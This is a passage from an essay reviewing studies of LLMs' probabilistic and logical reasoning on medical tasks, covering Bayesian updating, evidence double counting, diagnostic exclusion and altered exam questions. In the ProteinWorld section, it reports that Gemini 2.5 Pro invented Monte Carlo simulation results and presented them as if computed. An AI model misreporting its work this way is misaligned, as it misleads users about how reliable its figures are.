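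*LLM4CKD* (Kabir and Munira, 2026) tested five small LLMs on 284 adults from a community survey in Bangladesh, 112 of whom had early kidney disease, and estimated how much weight each LLM gave to nine risk factors. Four of the five ranked diabetes first or second, while a neural network trained on the survey ranked it seventh. Kidney disease was 1.6 times as common in people with diabetes as in others. It was 2.8 times as common in people with red blood cells in their urine, but most of the LLMs ranked that factor sixth or lower. The LLMs' weights were sensible in general but did not suit these data. The LLMs' rankings are approximate because the researchers inferred them from simpler models fitted to imitate the LLMs.

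The LLMs also learned the local weights poorly from examples. Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters, 2025) had an AUROC of 0.867 with four labelled patients in the prompt and 0.874 with 32. With the same increase in examples, the average accuracy of TabPFN, the transformer for tables, on sick and healthy patients rose from 66% to 82%.

Defenders of the pattern-matching view can argue that a fine-tuned LLM is in effect another trained baseline like XGBoost, which nobody credits with logical reasoning. Shin and Kim's results give this some support, because their trained models lost about 0.1 in average AUROC on another hospital's records. The reasoning version also predicted an average 57% chance of a long stay, when only 31% of patients had one. But a conventional medical-record model lost about as much AUROC, so the drop reflects differences between hospitals more than a weakness specific to LLMs.

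The reply is right about fine-tuned models, but it also weakens an argument for its own position. If fitting weights isn't evidence of logic, then GPT-4 doing worse than a model with fitted weights in Zhi and colleagues' study doesn't show that GPT-4 lacks logic.

These results cannot show whether the untrained models' errors come from not knowing how much weight to give each predictor or from combining the predictors incorrectly, because training on outcomes can correct both problems at once. Separating the two would require a test that puts a fitted regression's coefficients in the prompt, and none of these studies ran one.

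## Revising a probability as evidence arrives

Evidence about a patient usually arrives in pieces. A doctor hears about a symptom, orders a test and gets the result a day later, and the probability of each disease should change at every step. Bayes' rule determines by how much. In terms of odds instead of log-odds, it is a multiplication:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

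Suppose 1% of the people who take a test for a disease have it. The test's sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, is 91%, so 9% of healthy people test positive. A positive result is therefore 0.90 / 0.09 = 10 times as probable in a sick person as in a healthy one. It raises the odds of disease from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9%.

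Counting people gives the same answer. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of those test positive. So do 891 of the 9,900 healthy people. Only 90 of the 981 positive results, about 9%, come from sick people. The wrong answer of 90% is tempting because that number is in the question and the test sounds accurate.

Revising a probability as evidence arrives is the cleanest test of quantified inference because the researcher knows the exact answer. The question gives the weight of each piece of evidence, which a hospital record does not, so a wrong answer means that the model combined the weights badly. The researcher needs no patients, outcomes or trained baseline, and can change the numbers as often as necessary to rule out a memorised answer.

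### GPT-4 and 553 clinicians

In an early comparison with clinicians, the results depended heavily on whether the question supplied the numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) took five cases from an earlier survey of 553 American clinicians and ran each through GPT-4 100 times. Four cases described patients and asked for the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The fifth was a statistics problem about a hypothetical test. The table gives the median answers.

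| Case | Correct range | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
| Pneumonia, after a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive result | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart), before the test | 1–4% | 3% | 10% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, after a positive result | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary infection, before the test | 0–1% | 26% | 20% |
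| Urinary infection, after a positive result | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
| Hypothetical test, after a positive result | 2% | 2% | 95% |

GPT-4 solved the statistics problem almost every time, while the typical clinician was wrong by 93 percentage points. Both were far off on cardiac ischaemia and the urinary case. The question presented the urinary case as an infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine without symptoms, which some clinicians noticed and GPT-4 apparently did not.

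In the ischaemia case, GPT-4's starting estimate of 3% was correct, but it then treated a weak test as a very strong one. Raising the estimate to 69% meant multiplying the odds by about 72, whereas the correct ranges imply a likelihood ratio of only 2 or 3. The clinicians' medians imply a ratio of about 21, which is also much too high. GPT-4 had shown on the fifth case that it could apply Bayes' rule, but here nobody had told it how informative the test was.

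GPT-4's average error was lower than the clinicians' before the test and after a negative result in every case that included those estimates. This comparison favors GPT-4 because answers from 100 runs of one model vary less than answers from 553 people. In the urinary case, for example, GPT-4's median estimate before the test was further from the truth than the clinicians' median, but its average error was smaller because few of its answers were extremely high.

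### The probability of the next word

An LLM computes a probability for each possible next token, and these probabilities might be used to estimate how likely a diagnosis is. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, using the records of 660 hospital patients. They asked two models that are now old, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, whether the patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. They converted each model's scores for the two letters into a probability, and also asked for a percentage in words.

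Both methods ranked the patients about as well as chance, with an average AUROC of 0.499 for the letters and 0.509 for the stated percentages. The probabilities from the letters all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, even though 43% of the patients had sepsis and only 11% had heart failure. The calibration error for heart failure was 0.21 for one model and 0.25 for the other, about the same as predicting one-third for every patient.

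A next-word probability measures how likely a text is to continue with a particular word. It depends on the wording of the question and the format of the answer as well as on the patient, and ordinary training does not tie it to how often such patients are ill. Training on outcomes can, as it did when Jang and colleagues fine-tuned models on intensive care records. Gao and colleagues found that their models also contained some of the information needed to predict illness. A conventional classifier trained on the models' internal values predicted sepsis nearly as well as one trained on the raw data.

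The same doubt applies to experiments that treat token probabilities as beliefs. Imran and colleagues, who used token probabilities to compare models' updates with Bayes' theorem, acknowledge that these may not be the beliefs a model acts on. Most later studies therefore prompt the model to state its probabilities, but the stated numbers may not be consistent with one another.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

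Probabilities are coherent if they obey the basic rules of probability; for example, the chances of rain and no rain must add up to 100%. Someone who gives rain 60% and no rain 50% should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains and 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it doesn't. Together the bets cost $1.10 and always return $1, so the person is certain to lose 10 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and any incoherent set of probabilities allows one.

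In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of real events. They checked whether a model gave the same probability to two wordings of the same event, whether it gave a broader event at least as high a probability as a narrower one, and whether its probabilities for all possible outcomes added up to 100%. When the related questions were asked in separate conversations, most models broke most of these rules in over half of the scenarios. When the questions were asked in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, in one of 30. The models could therefore keep their probabilities consistent when they could see their earlier answers, but their answers in separate conversations did not come from one stable set of beliefs.

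Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* that GPT-5's probability judgments were more coherent than people's. Before the 2020 American election, participants had judged the chances of Joe Biden or Donald Trump winning various states and combinations of states. The researchers gave GPT-5 the same questions, along with the age, sex, education and region of each of 553 participants. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up almost perfectly. It sometimes rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible, but it never rated them as more likely than each of them alone, an error that people do make.

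The order of questions can change a model's conclusion. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem about a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated the chance that each was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that one of them had performed surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery, and almost always gave 0% for nurses, which implies that the person who operated must be the doctor. Claude put the chance of this at 100% in all 210 sessions that asked about the shares first, but its median answer was 95% when that question came last. Question order had a smaller effect on people's answers.

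Coherence is necessary for Bayesian reasoning but does not make probabilities accurate. As Imannezhad and colleagues point out, a forecast of a 10% chance of rain in London in December would be badly misleading even if it were consistent with other forecasts. A stricter test compares a model's probabilities with those that follow from the evidence.

### Twenty questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues made that comparison in two settings. In the first, 20 Questions, the model had to identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. It kept a list of candidates and gave each a probability after every answer. Nobody knows the true probability that an otter "swims often", so the researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the model's own estimates of how well each animal fitted each answer. This tested whether the model's probabilities followed from its own estimates. For example,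 if the model estimates that a "yes" is five times as likely for an otter as for a camel, a "yes" should multiply the odds of otter against camel by five.

The second setting, ProteinWorld, has an external right answer. A program generated imaginary worlds, each with eight types of protein, eight hidden properties and six experiments. The prompt gave the model the starting probabilities, the distribution of each property in each protein and how each experiment worked. After each experimental result, the model had to give the probability of each protein. In simple worlds, an experiment revealed the exact value of one property, so a short formula gave the answer. In hard worlds, the properties depended on each other and the measurements were noisy, so no such formula existed.

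The researchers scored the answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(h) is the correct probability of hypothesis h and q(h) is the model's, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(h) × ln(p(h) / q(h))

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. In words, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the correct probability and the model's, and averages it over the hypotheses with the correct probabilities as weights. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same. It becomes very large when a model nearly rules out a hypothesis that the evidence still supports, an error that matters because later evidence can hardly revive a hypothesis with a probability of zero.

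In one example, a small world with four proteins, an experiment measured a property called the Helix-Torsion Index at −1.47. This index has a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43 for the protein Xylocorein, and a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81 for Nebulase. According to the formula for a bell curve, the measurement is 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and practically impossible for the other two. All four proteins were equally likely at the start, so the correct probabilities are 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase.

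With its reasoning mode off, Gemma 4 31B answered 64.3% and 35.7%. It identified the more likely protein and correctly excluded two others, but these probabilities imply a likelihood ratio of 1.8, when the correct ratio is 29. Their KL divergence from the correct answer is about 0.32. With the reasoning mode on, the model wrote out the bell-curve formula, put in each protein's numbers and got 96.7% and 3.3%.

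The full experiment had the same result. Without reasoning mode, all five models, including two from 2024, drifted far from the correct probabilities after a few pieces of evidence in both settings. By the end, they gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian program that chose its own experiments did. Three newer models also had a reasoning mode. With it on, their divergence was close to zero in the simple protein worlds, however many experiments they saw, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal program throughout. In 20 Questions, it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Filbry and colleagues found that the remaining errors in the simple worlds were arithmetic mistakes or cases where the model reached its length limit before finishing.

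The model is unlikely to have recalled these answers. No text in its training data gives the probability that a sample is Xylocorein, because the program invented the protein and drew the means and variances at random. The model also cannot have a typical value to use instead, as it might for a middle-aged smoker. It must have learned Bayes' rule and the bell-curve formula from its training text, but applying a known rule correctly to new numbers counts as logical inference, even if a defender of the pattern-matching view would call the rule a very general pattern.

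The hard worlds exposed a different weakness. The right method there is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random examples of each protein and compares how often they would produce the observed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method without a hint but had no way to run a program, so it made up results and reported them as if it had run the simulation. Filbry and colleagues then told it not to simulate, and in a third version let it run code. The table gives its answers for one hard world after two experiments. The last row shows divergences calculated from these answers.

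| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | With code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |
| *KL divergence* | – | 1.1 | 4.9 | under 0.01 |

In the made-up simulation, the model assigned 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. Without simulation, it reasoned from each property's average, ignored variation between samples, and wrongly ruled out two proteins whose correct probabilities totaled 42%. That is why this column has the largest divergence. With code, the model wrote a correct program that drew a million samples per protein, and it performed as well as the ideal program across all the hard worlds.

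Gemini set up the problem correctly every time, so it failed at the calculation, not at choosing the rule. This is somewhat reassuring to a researcher who can check the working, but much less so to a user, who sees a precise figure and a plausible description of how the model got it. Gemma 4 31B did not invent a simulation in this situation, so not every model has this fault.

These results also help explain why models failed on tables with many columns, where they had to discover the kind of information that ProteinWorld's prompts stated.

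### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, and each report on it is right 65% of the time, whichever answer is true. One "yes" report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86 and raises the probability of "yes" to 65%. Three independent "yes" reports multiply the odds by 1.86³ = 6.4, which raises the probability to about 86%. But if the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability stays at 65%.

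Suppose a doctor writes "probable heart failure" in a patient's notes after a quick examination. A second doctor pastes the phrase into the admission note, and a third copies it into the discharge summary. A model given this record receives three mentions of the diagnosis, but only one doctor has formed an opinion. If the second doctor had examined the patient after reading the first note, the second opinion would add evidence, though less than an independent one.

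*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested these intermediate cases. In its problems, two sources each observe a hidden yes-or-no fact, possibly wrongly, and each issues three reports that may misstate what it observed. Each report is right about the fact 65% of the time. To raise the correlation between a source's reports from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies), the researchers moved errors from the reports to the source's observation. The prompt stated all the probabilities and which reports shared a source.

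At a correlation of 0.3, for instance, a source is right 74.9% of the time and each report misstates its source 19.9% of the time. Three reports of "yes" can come about in two ways: the source observed "yes" and all three reports are faithful, or it observed "no" and all three are wrong. If the true answer is yes, the probability of three such reports is

0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ ≈ 0.387

If the true answer is no, the two source probabilities swap and the total is about 0.135. The likelihood ratio is 2.87, so a probability of 50% rises to 74%. In the table, the weight of three agreeing reports is the number of independent reports that would move the probability as far. The last column gives the weight that best fits Claude Haiku 5.5's answers.

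| Correlation between reports | Correct weight | Correct probability from even odds | Claude Haiku 5.5's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 86% | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.18 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% | 2.91 |

Four current models each answered 2,976 such problems without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two. Haiku always gave agreeing reports too much weight, and counted three copies of one report almost as three separate reports. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake of staying too close to the starting probability, which it repeated unchanged in about half of the problems.

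Of the four models, only the two with some reasoning switched on got the answers right. This agrees with the ProteinWorld results but does not prove that reasoning made the difference, because Opus and Sol may also be stronger in other ways.

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This is right when the later reports are copies, but it discards real evidence when the reports are at least partly independent. Shao and colleagues measured error as the average squared distance from the exact probability.

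Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, which raised their error with independent reports from almost nothing to 0.044, equivalent to being wrong by about 21 percentage points. Haiku also followed it closely. Its error rose by 0.030 with independent reports and fell by 0.030 with copies, where overcounting had most increased its error. Luna mostly failed to follow the instruction, but its error with independent reports fell by 0.014 because the answers it gave instead were closer to the truth than its earlier ones.

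The value of the instruction therefore depends on what the model was doing without it, and checking whether the model obeys would have picked out the wrong cases. A gentler note, which warned against both overcounting and undercounting but gave no numbers, never noticeably harmed any of the four models, but it helped less than the strict instruction where Haiku was counting copies.

### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

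Models that update probabilities badly can learn to do it better. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had a model act as a travel agent. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated customer and then learns which one the customer wanted. The flights differ in departure time, length, number of stops and price. The customer has fixed preferences among these features but never states them, so the model has to infer them from the customer's choices.

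A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from 2024, stayed at 37%, barely better than guessing. The larger Llama 3 70B improved from 45% to 58%, and people improved from 39% to 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not meaningfully help, but the models studied predate the current generation of reasoning models.

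The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of each of three small models. One version learned from a teacher that always recommended the flight the customer wanted, and the other learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows Gemma's accuracy after five rounds on the flight task and on two tasks it was not trained on.

| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
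|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on the right answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |

Training the model on the program's educated guesses worked better than training it on the right answers. A likely reason is that nobody can know the customer's wishes in the first round, so a right answer at that point teaches the model nothing about how to use evidence. The program's guess, by contrast, always follows from the choices made so far.

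The skill transferred to other tasks, though these were fairly similar to the flight task. The hotel task has the same structure with different features. The shopping task differs more, because it uses real product descriptions and has no simple formula for the customer's wishes, and the gain there was smaller. Training directly on shopping data worked better than this transfer. With human customers, only the fine-tuned models improved from round to round. But the original models started well, because most people want cheap flights and a model can guess that without any evidence. All these tasks involve inferring someone's preferences from their choices, so the study doesn't show whether the models would also revise a diagnosis better.

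Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined whether training had given versions of Gemma something like a belief or only made their guesses better. They could read approximate probabilities for the customer's preferences from the activity in the network's middle layers. They then replaced part of that activity with a pattern representing a different preference, such as a strong liking for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should not. The version trained on the Bayesian program passed 77% of the time. The version trained on the right answers passed 52% of the time, close to chance, even though its activity also contained some information about preferences.

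In another test, the researchers used a formula to calculate the best recommendation from the beliefs they had read from each network. For the Bayesian version, these recommendations agreed with the ideal program's in 86% of cases, compared with 84% for the model's own. The model was therefore using its beliefs almost fully, and most of its remaining error came from the beliefs themselves. For the other version, the formula raised agreement from 69% to 78%, so that model failed to use some of what it had encoded.

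This is some of the most direct evidence that an LLM can hold an uncertain estimate and act on it. The evidence is incomplete because the intervention worked only when it covered many tokens and several layers, and Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model is not a full Bayesian decision maker. The model was also small and specially trained, so the result is weak evidence of how an ordinary chatbot reaches its answers.

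### Where the likelihoods come from

Models that can reason before answering now combine stated probabilities almost perfectly, but in clinical practice those probabilities aren't given. A doctor has to know or estimate how common the disease is among similar patients, how much more often a finding occurs with the disease than without it, and how far two findings overlap. An error in any of these makes the result wrong even if the calculation is perfect. For the test at the start of this section, a positive result means a 9% chance of disease if the prior is 1%, but 71% if the prior is 20%.

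On 998 of their problems, Shao and colleagues withheld the error rates of the sources and the correlation between reports, and described the dependence only in words, at one of four levels. Opus had matched the exact answer on all 998 when it had the numbers. Without them, it came within 0.001 on 319, and Sol did so on 435. The models could not have known the exact values, so their misses are not failures of logic, and the two versions of the test also differed in other ways. Most medical records provide less information about how one finding relates to another than a description such as "somewhat dependent" does.

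A model's error can come from its starting probability or its likelihood ratio, depending on the problem. In experiments with biased coins, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires and that their errors came mostly from poor starting probabilities. For cardiac ischaemia, GPT-4's starting probability was right, but its likelihood ratio was more than 20 times too high. A doctor could correct that error by putting the test's sensitivity and specificity in the prompt, if someone had measured them in similar patients. The best available figure is often a range. For example, the reference answer for Rodman and colleagues' pneumonia patient after a positive test was 46% to 65%.

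## Clinical problems in which the familiar answer is wrong

Many clinical questions resemble questions in textbooks and exam guides, so a model could answer them from memory. To separate memory from inference, researchers write questions on which the two lead to different answers.

Suppose an exam question describes a child with a bacterial throat infection, and the usual answer is penicillin. Moving the child's age to the end of the question doesn't affect the logic, so the answer should stay the same. Adding a severe penicillin allergy changes only a few words but rules out penicillin, so the answer should change. If a model fails either test, something other than the logic of the question influenced its answer.

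That conclusion is justified only if the altered question has one right answer, the model knows the medical facts involved, and the change did not simply make the question harder for everyone. Few studies meet all three conditions.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

Jullien and colleagues tested models' medical knowledge separately from their use of it. They wrote 40 items, ten for each of four kinds of clinical inference. Each item has a premise, such as a patient description or a trial result, and a statement. The model must decide whether the premise entails the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). They also wrote two true-or-false probes for each item, one that applies the relevant fact correctly and one that gets it wrong.

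Six models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, answered every item ten times, both with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The averages below cover all models and both prompts. Guessing would give about 33% on the items and 50% on the probes.

| Kind of inference | What the model must do | Average accuracy | Best accuracy | Average on probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | Notice that a result without a comparison group does not show that a treatment works | 46% | 77% | 93% |
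| Compositional grounding | Judge the drug, dose and patient together | 5% | 19% | 96% |
| Epistemic verification | Weigh the evidence against a clinician's opinion | 24% | 33% | 93% |
| Risk state abstraction | Consider how severe a harm is as well as how common | 9% | 27% | 86% |

In one item on compositional grounding, a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Models must judge the statement that the treatment should improve her blood sugar control, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys in the long term. The label in the answer key is "contradiction", because metformin at this dose could cause a dangerous build-up of acid in her blood. Models recognised a statement of this danger as true in the probe. On the item itself, one answer was "contradiction", with the danger given as the reason. Another was "neutral",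 on the grounds that metformin is not known to protect the kidneys, with no account taken of the danger.

The second answer missed a possible harm to the patient, but its label is defensible. A drug can be dangerous and still lower blood sugar, so the premise is a reason not to prescribe the drug, but it doesn't make the statement false. Jullien and colleagues themselves define a contradiction as a pair of sentences that can never both be true.

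The answer key for causal attribution has a similar problem. In one item, 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with an antibacterial cream, and the statement to be judged is that the cream speeds healing. Without a comparison group, the result neither proves nor disproves the statement. The correct label is therefore "neutral" in the paper's discussion, but it is "contradiction" in the paper's template for these items. If the scoring followed the template, models that reasoned correctly got no credit.

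Some scores are too low to be explained by ignorance. OpenAI's o3 scored 0% on compositional grounding and on risk, where random guessing would score about a third, while the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, scored highest on risk. A model that scores zero consistently gives answers that differ from the key, which may be because it follows a bad shortcut or because it interprets the question more strictly than the people who wrote the key. The prompt for the main items encourages a strict interpretation because it is only about "the relationship between the statement and the premise", whereas the prompt for the probes includes an instruction to use "established medical knowledge". The probes also supply the relevant fact, and recognising a fact is easier than recalling it.

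Other answers are wrong under any interpretation. In one item, a young woman has a fever, flank pain, painful urination and *E. coli* in her urine, but her physician blames a pulled muscle. Some answers were that she had no urinary infection because the physician had said so. In another item, a model judged pneumonia unlikely and agreed that it was therefore "ruled out".

Jullien and colleagues attribute the gap between items and probes to "a deeper architectural deficit", meaning that the networks lack the internal structure to combine facts. Their experiment cannot show this, because they measured only answers and did not compare architectures or look inside a network. They also found that telling GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step raised its accuracy on causal attribution from 22% to 64%, which counts against their explanation because a prompt does not change a network's architecture.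 They do call their conclusions "indicative rather than definitive", given that there are only ten items of each kind.

### Findings that exclude a disease

*Deductive Constraint Satisfaction vs. Prevalence Priors* (2026) introduced DiagRare, a test in which the right diagnosis follows from stated rules. It contains 696 short cases covering 58 diseases, and each case lists which findings are present and which are absent. Experts curated the catalogue that links diseases to findings.

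The absence of a finding can rule out a disease. If every patient with a certain disease has a fever, a patient without a fever does not have that disease. Logicians call this step *modus tollens*. In Bayesian terms, the absence of fever has a likelihood ratio of zero, which eliminates the disease no matter how common it is. A finding that is present settles the diagnosis only if no other disease in the catalogue causes it.

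The accuracy of five leading models ranged from 31.6% to 100%. The weakest made 476 errors, and in 278 of them it gave the same common diagnosis to patients who had 45 different diseases. Its answers, measured by entropy, were as varied as if it had chosen evenly among about 10 diseases instead of 58. A model that ignored the exclusions and answered with what patients usually have would produce this pattern.

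Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in a subtler way. On rare diseases, it ranked the correct diagnosis in its top three 99.7% of the time, but first only 86.3% of the time. The study's explanation is that the model deduced the right candidates but ranked them partly by how common each disease is. Stating more absent findings raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 97.0%, as expected of any solver that uses exclusions. Stating more present findings lowered its accuracy, which is harder to reconcile with deduction because extra true facts never invalidate a valid conclusion. The drop may instead have occurred because the cases with many present findings involved diseases that are harder to tell apart.

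The perfect score matters most for the general dispute, because one counterexample would refute the claim that no LLM can reason deductively about a diagnosis, and a model that solves all 696 cases is a strong candidate. The score also suggests that the cases have answers a solver can find. A faulty answer key therefore cannot explain the weakest model's 476 errors. No model came close to a perfect score on the items by Jullien and colleagues, so a faulty key could still explain the errors on that test.

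A perfect score is better evidence of the model's accuracy than of how it reached its answers. It might have applied the exclusions one by one, or learned associations between findings and diseases that were accurate enough to make this unnecessary. By a standard rule of thumb, no errors in 696 attempts implies an error rate below about 0.4% on similar cases. That limit does not apply to real medical records, in which findings are missing, ambiguous or wrong.

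### "All", "some" and "none"

Diagnosis mixes logic with medical knowledge, but formal logic can be tested with almost no knowledge. *Immediate Inference* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined the simplest inferences, those from one sentence to another. Its 5,284 items use four sentence forms: "All S are P", "No S are P", "Some S are P" and "Some S are not P". In one task, the model judges whether a rewritten sentence follows from the original. For example, "All mammals are animals" implies "No mammals are non-animals".

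Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got every item of that last type wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, the only two of the eight models with built-in reasoning, got 99% of them right and averaged about 98% on all the rewriting items. The next best, GPT-4.1, averaged 61%, and the weakest open model averaged 16%. Gemini, however, was right on only 10% of items that test whether "No S are P" implies "No non-P are non-S". The inference is invalid because, for example, no birds are mammals, but a trout is both a non-mammal and a non-bird.

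In another task, the prompt states that one sentence is true, and the model must say whether a second sentence with the same S and P is true, false or undetermined. Gemini scored 99.8% and o3 scored 77.1%. Nearly all of o3's errors were on four of the twelve combinations, and it scored at least 98.8% on each of the other eight.

| Given as true | Sentence to judge | Answer in the key | Answer in modern logic | o3's accuracy |
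|---|---|---|---|---|
| All S are P | No S are P | False | Undetermined | 22.8% |
| All S are P | Some S are P | True | Undetermined | 38.0% |
| No S are P | All S are P | False | Undetermined | 35.6% |
| No S are P | Some S are not P | True | Undetermined | 28.6% |

The answer key follows traditional logic, which, unlike modern logic, assumes that S has members. If a trial enrolled nobody over 90, then "All participants over 90 recovered" and "No participants over 90 recovered" are both true in modern logic, because neither has a counterexample. The two systems disagree on exactly these four combinations, so o3 was probably applying modern logic.

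Jiang and colleagues interpret the pattern as a model switching between reasoning and surface matching. They are right that o3 was inconsistent. In the rewriting task, it accepted 97% of inferences such as "All mammals are animals, so some animals are mammals", which assume that the group in question has members. It seems to have rejected that assumption elsewhere, which was also pedantic, since mammals plainly exist. But applying a convention inconsistently is a less serious fault than misunderstanding the word "all".

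*SylloBio-NLI* (Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested models on longer arguments with biomedical content. It filled 28 argument forms with the names of genes and pathways, which are groups of reactions in the body. In one example, every member of the pathway "Diseases of hemostasis" is also a member of the pathway "Disease", and the gene GP1BB is a member of "Diseases of hemostasis". The model must confirm that GP1BB is a member of "Disease". Another form is the disjunctive syllogism, in which a gene belongs to pathway A or pathway B, it does not belong to A, and so it belongs to B.

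Without examples in the prompt, eight small open models averaged 70% on the first form and 23% on the disjunctive syllogism. Guessing would give 50%. Expressing the same logic with negations, or with equivalent phrases such as "neither A nor B" for "not A and not B", also changed the results.

The scores below 50% are partly due to models that did not answer the question. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a usable answer to only 14% of items, so its overall accuracy of 11% is weak evidence about its logic. Examples in the prompt taught the base version of Llama-3-8B the answer format, but there was no sign that they taught it the logic. With examples, its share of usable answers rose from 1% to 68%, and its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, rose from 0.01 to 0.44. Its accuracy reached 35%, which means about half of its usable answers were right, as expected from guessing.

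### Taking away the right answer

MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams, no longer distinguishes between strong models. By April 2026, the best scores on the MedQA leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, were above 96%, and the company had stopped using the test on new models. A high score could reflect either medical reasoning or familiarity with this kind of question.

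In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues tested whether models reason or match patterns. They sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions.

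| Model | Original version | Altered version | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 | 42 of 68 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 | 40 of 68 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 | 33 of 68 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38.2 |

The article's text and table assign the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o differently, so the order of those three is uncertain. This does not affect the main contrast, which is that DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, lost far less than the rest.

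Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions because the clinical reasoning is the same, but removing the best option also changes the task. Many exam questions ask for the *best* next step, and a candidate can answer by comparing the options with each other. Once the best option is gone, the candidate has to decide whether the second best is wrong or only worse than the missing one. A doctor might hesitate too, and the clinician's rejection of 32 of the 100 altered questions shows that the change often leaves no clear answer. No people took the test, so nobody knows how much of the drop is specific to LLMs.

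The results also rule out the simplest account of pattern matching, in which a model chooses whichever option looks most like a remembered answer. Such a model would almost never choose "None of the other answers", but even Llama chose it correctly on 43% of the questions, and DeepSeek-R1 did so on 84%.

A later comparison found smaller drops, although it used harder questions and altered them in more than one way. *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) tested models on 100 MedQA questions chosen because most systems get them wrong, and on a matching set from MetaMedQA. MetaMedQA adds options such as "I don't know", replaces some right answers with "none of the above", and includes some questions about invented conditions or with vital information missing. OpenAI's o3 fell from 78% to 64%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 53% to 40%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 59% to 52%, and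 the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 from 54% to 48%.

### Questions designed to trigger a habit

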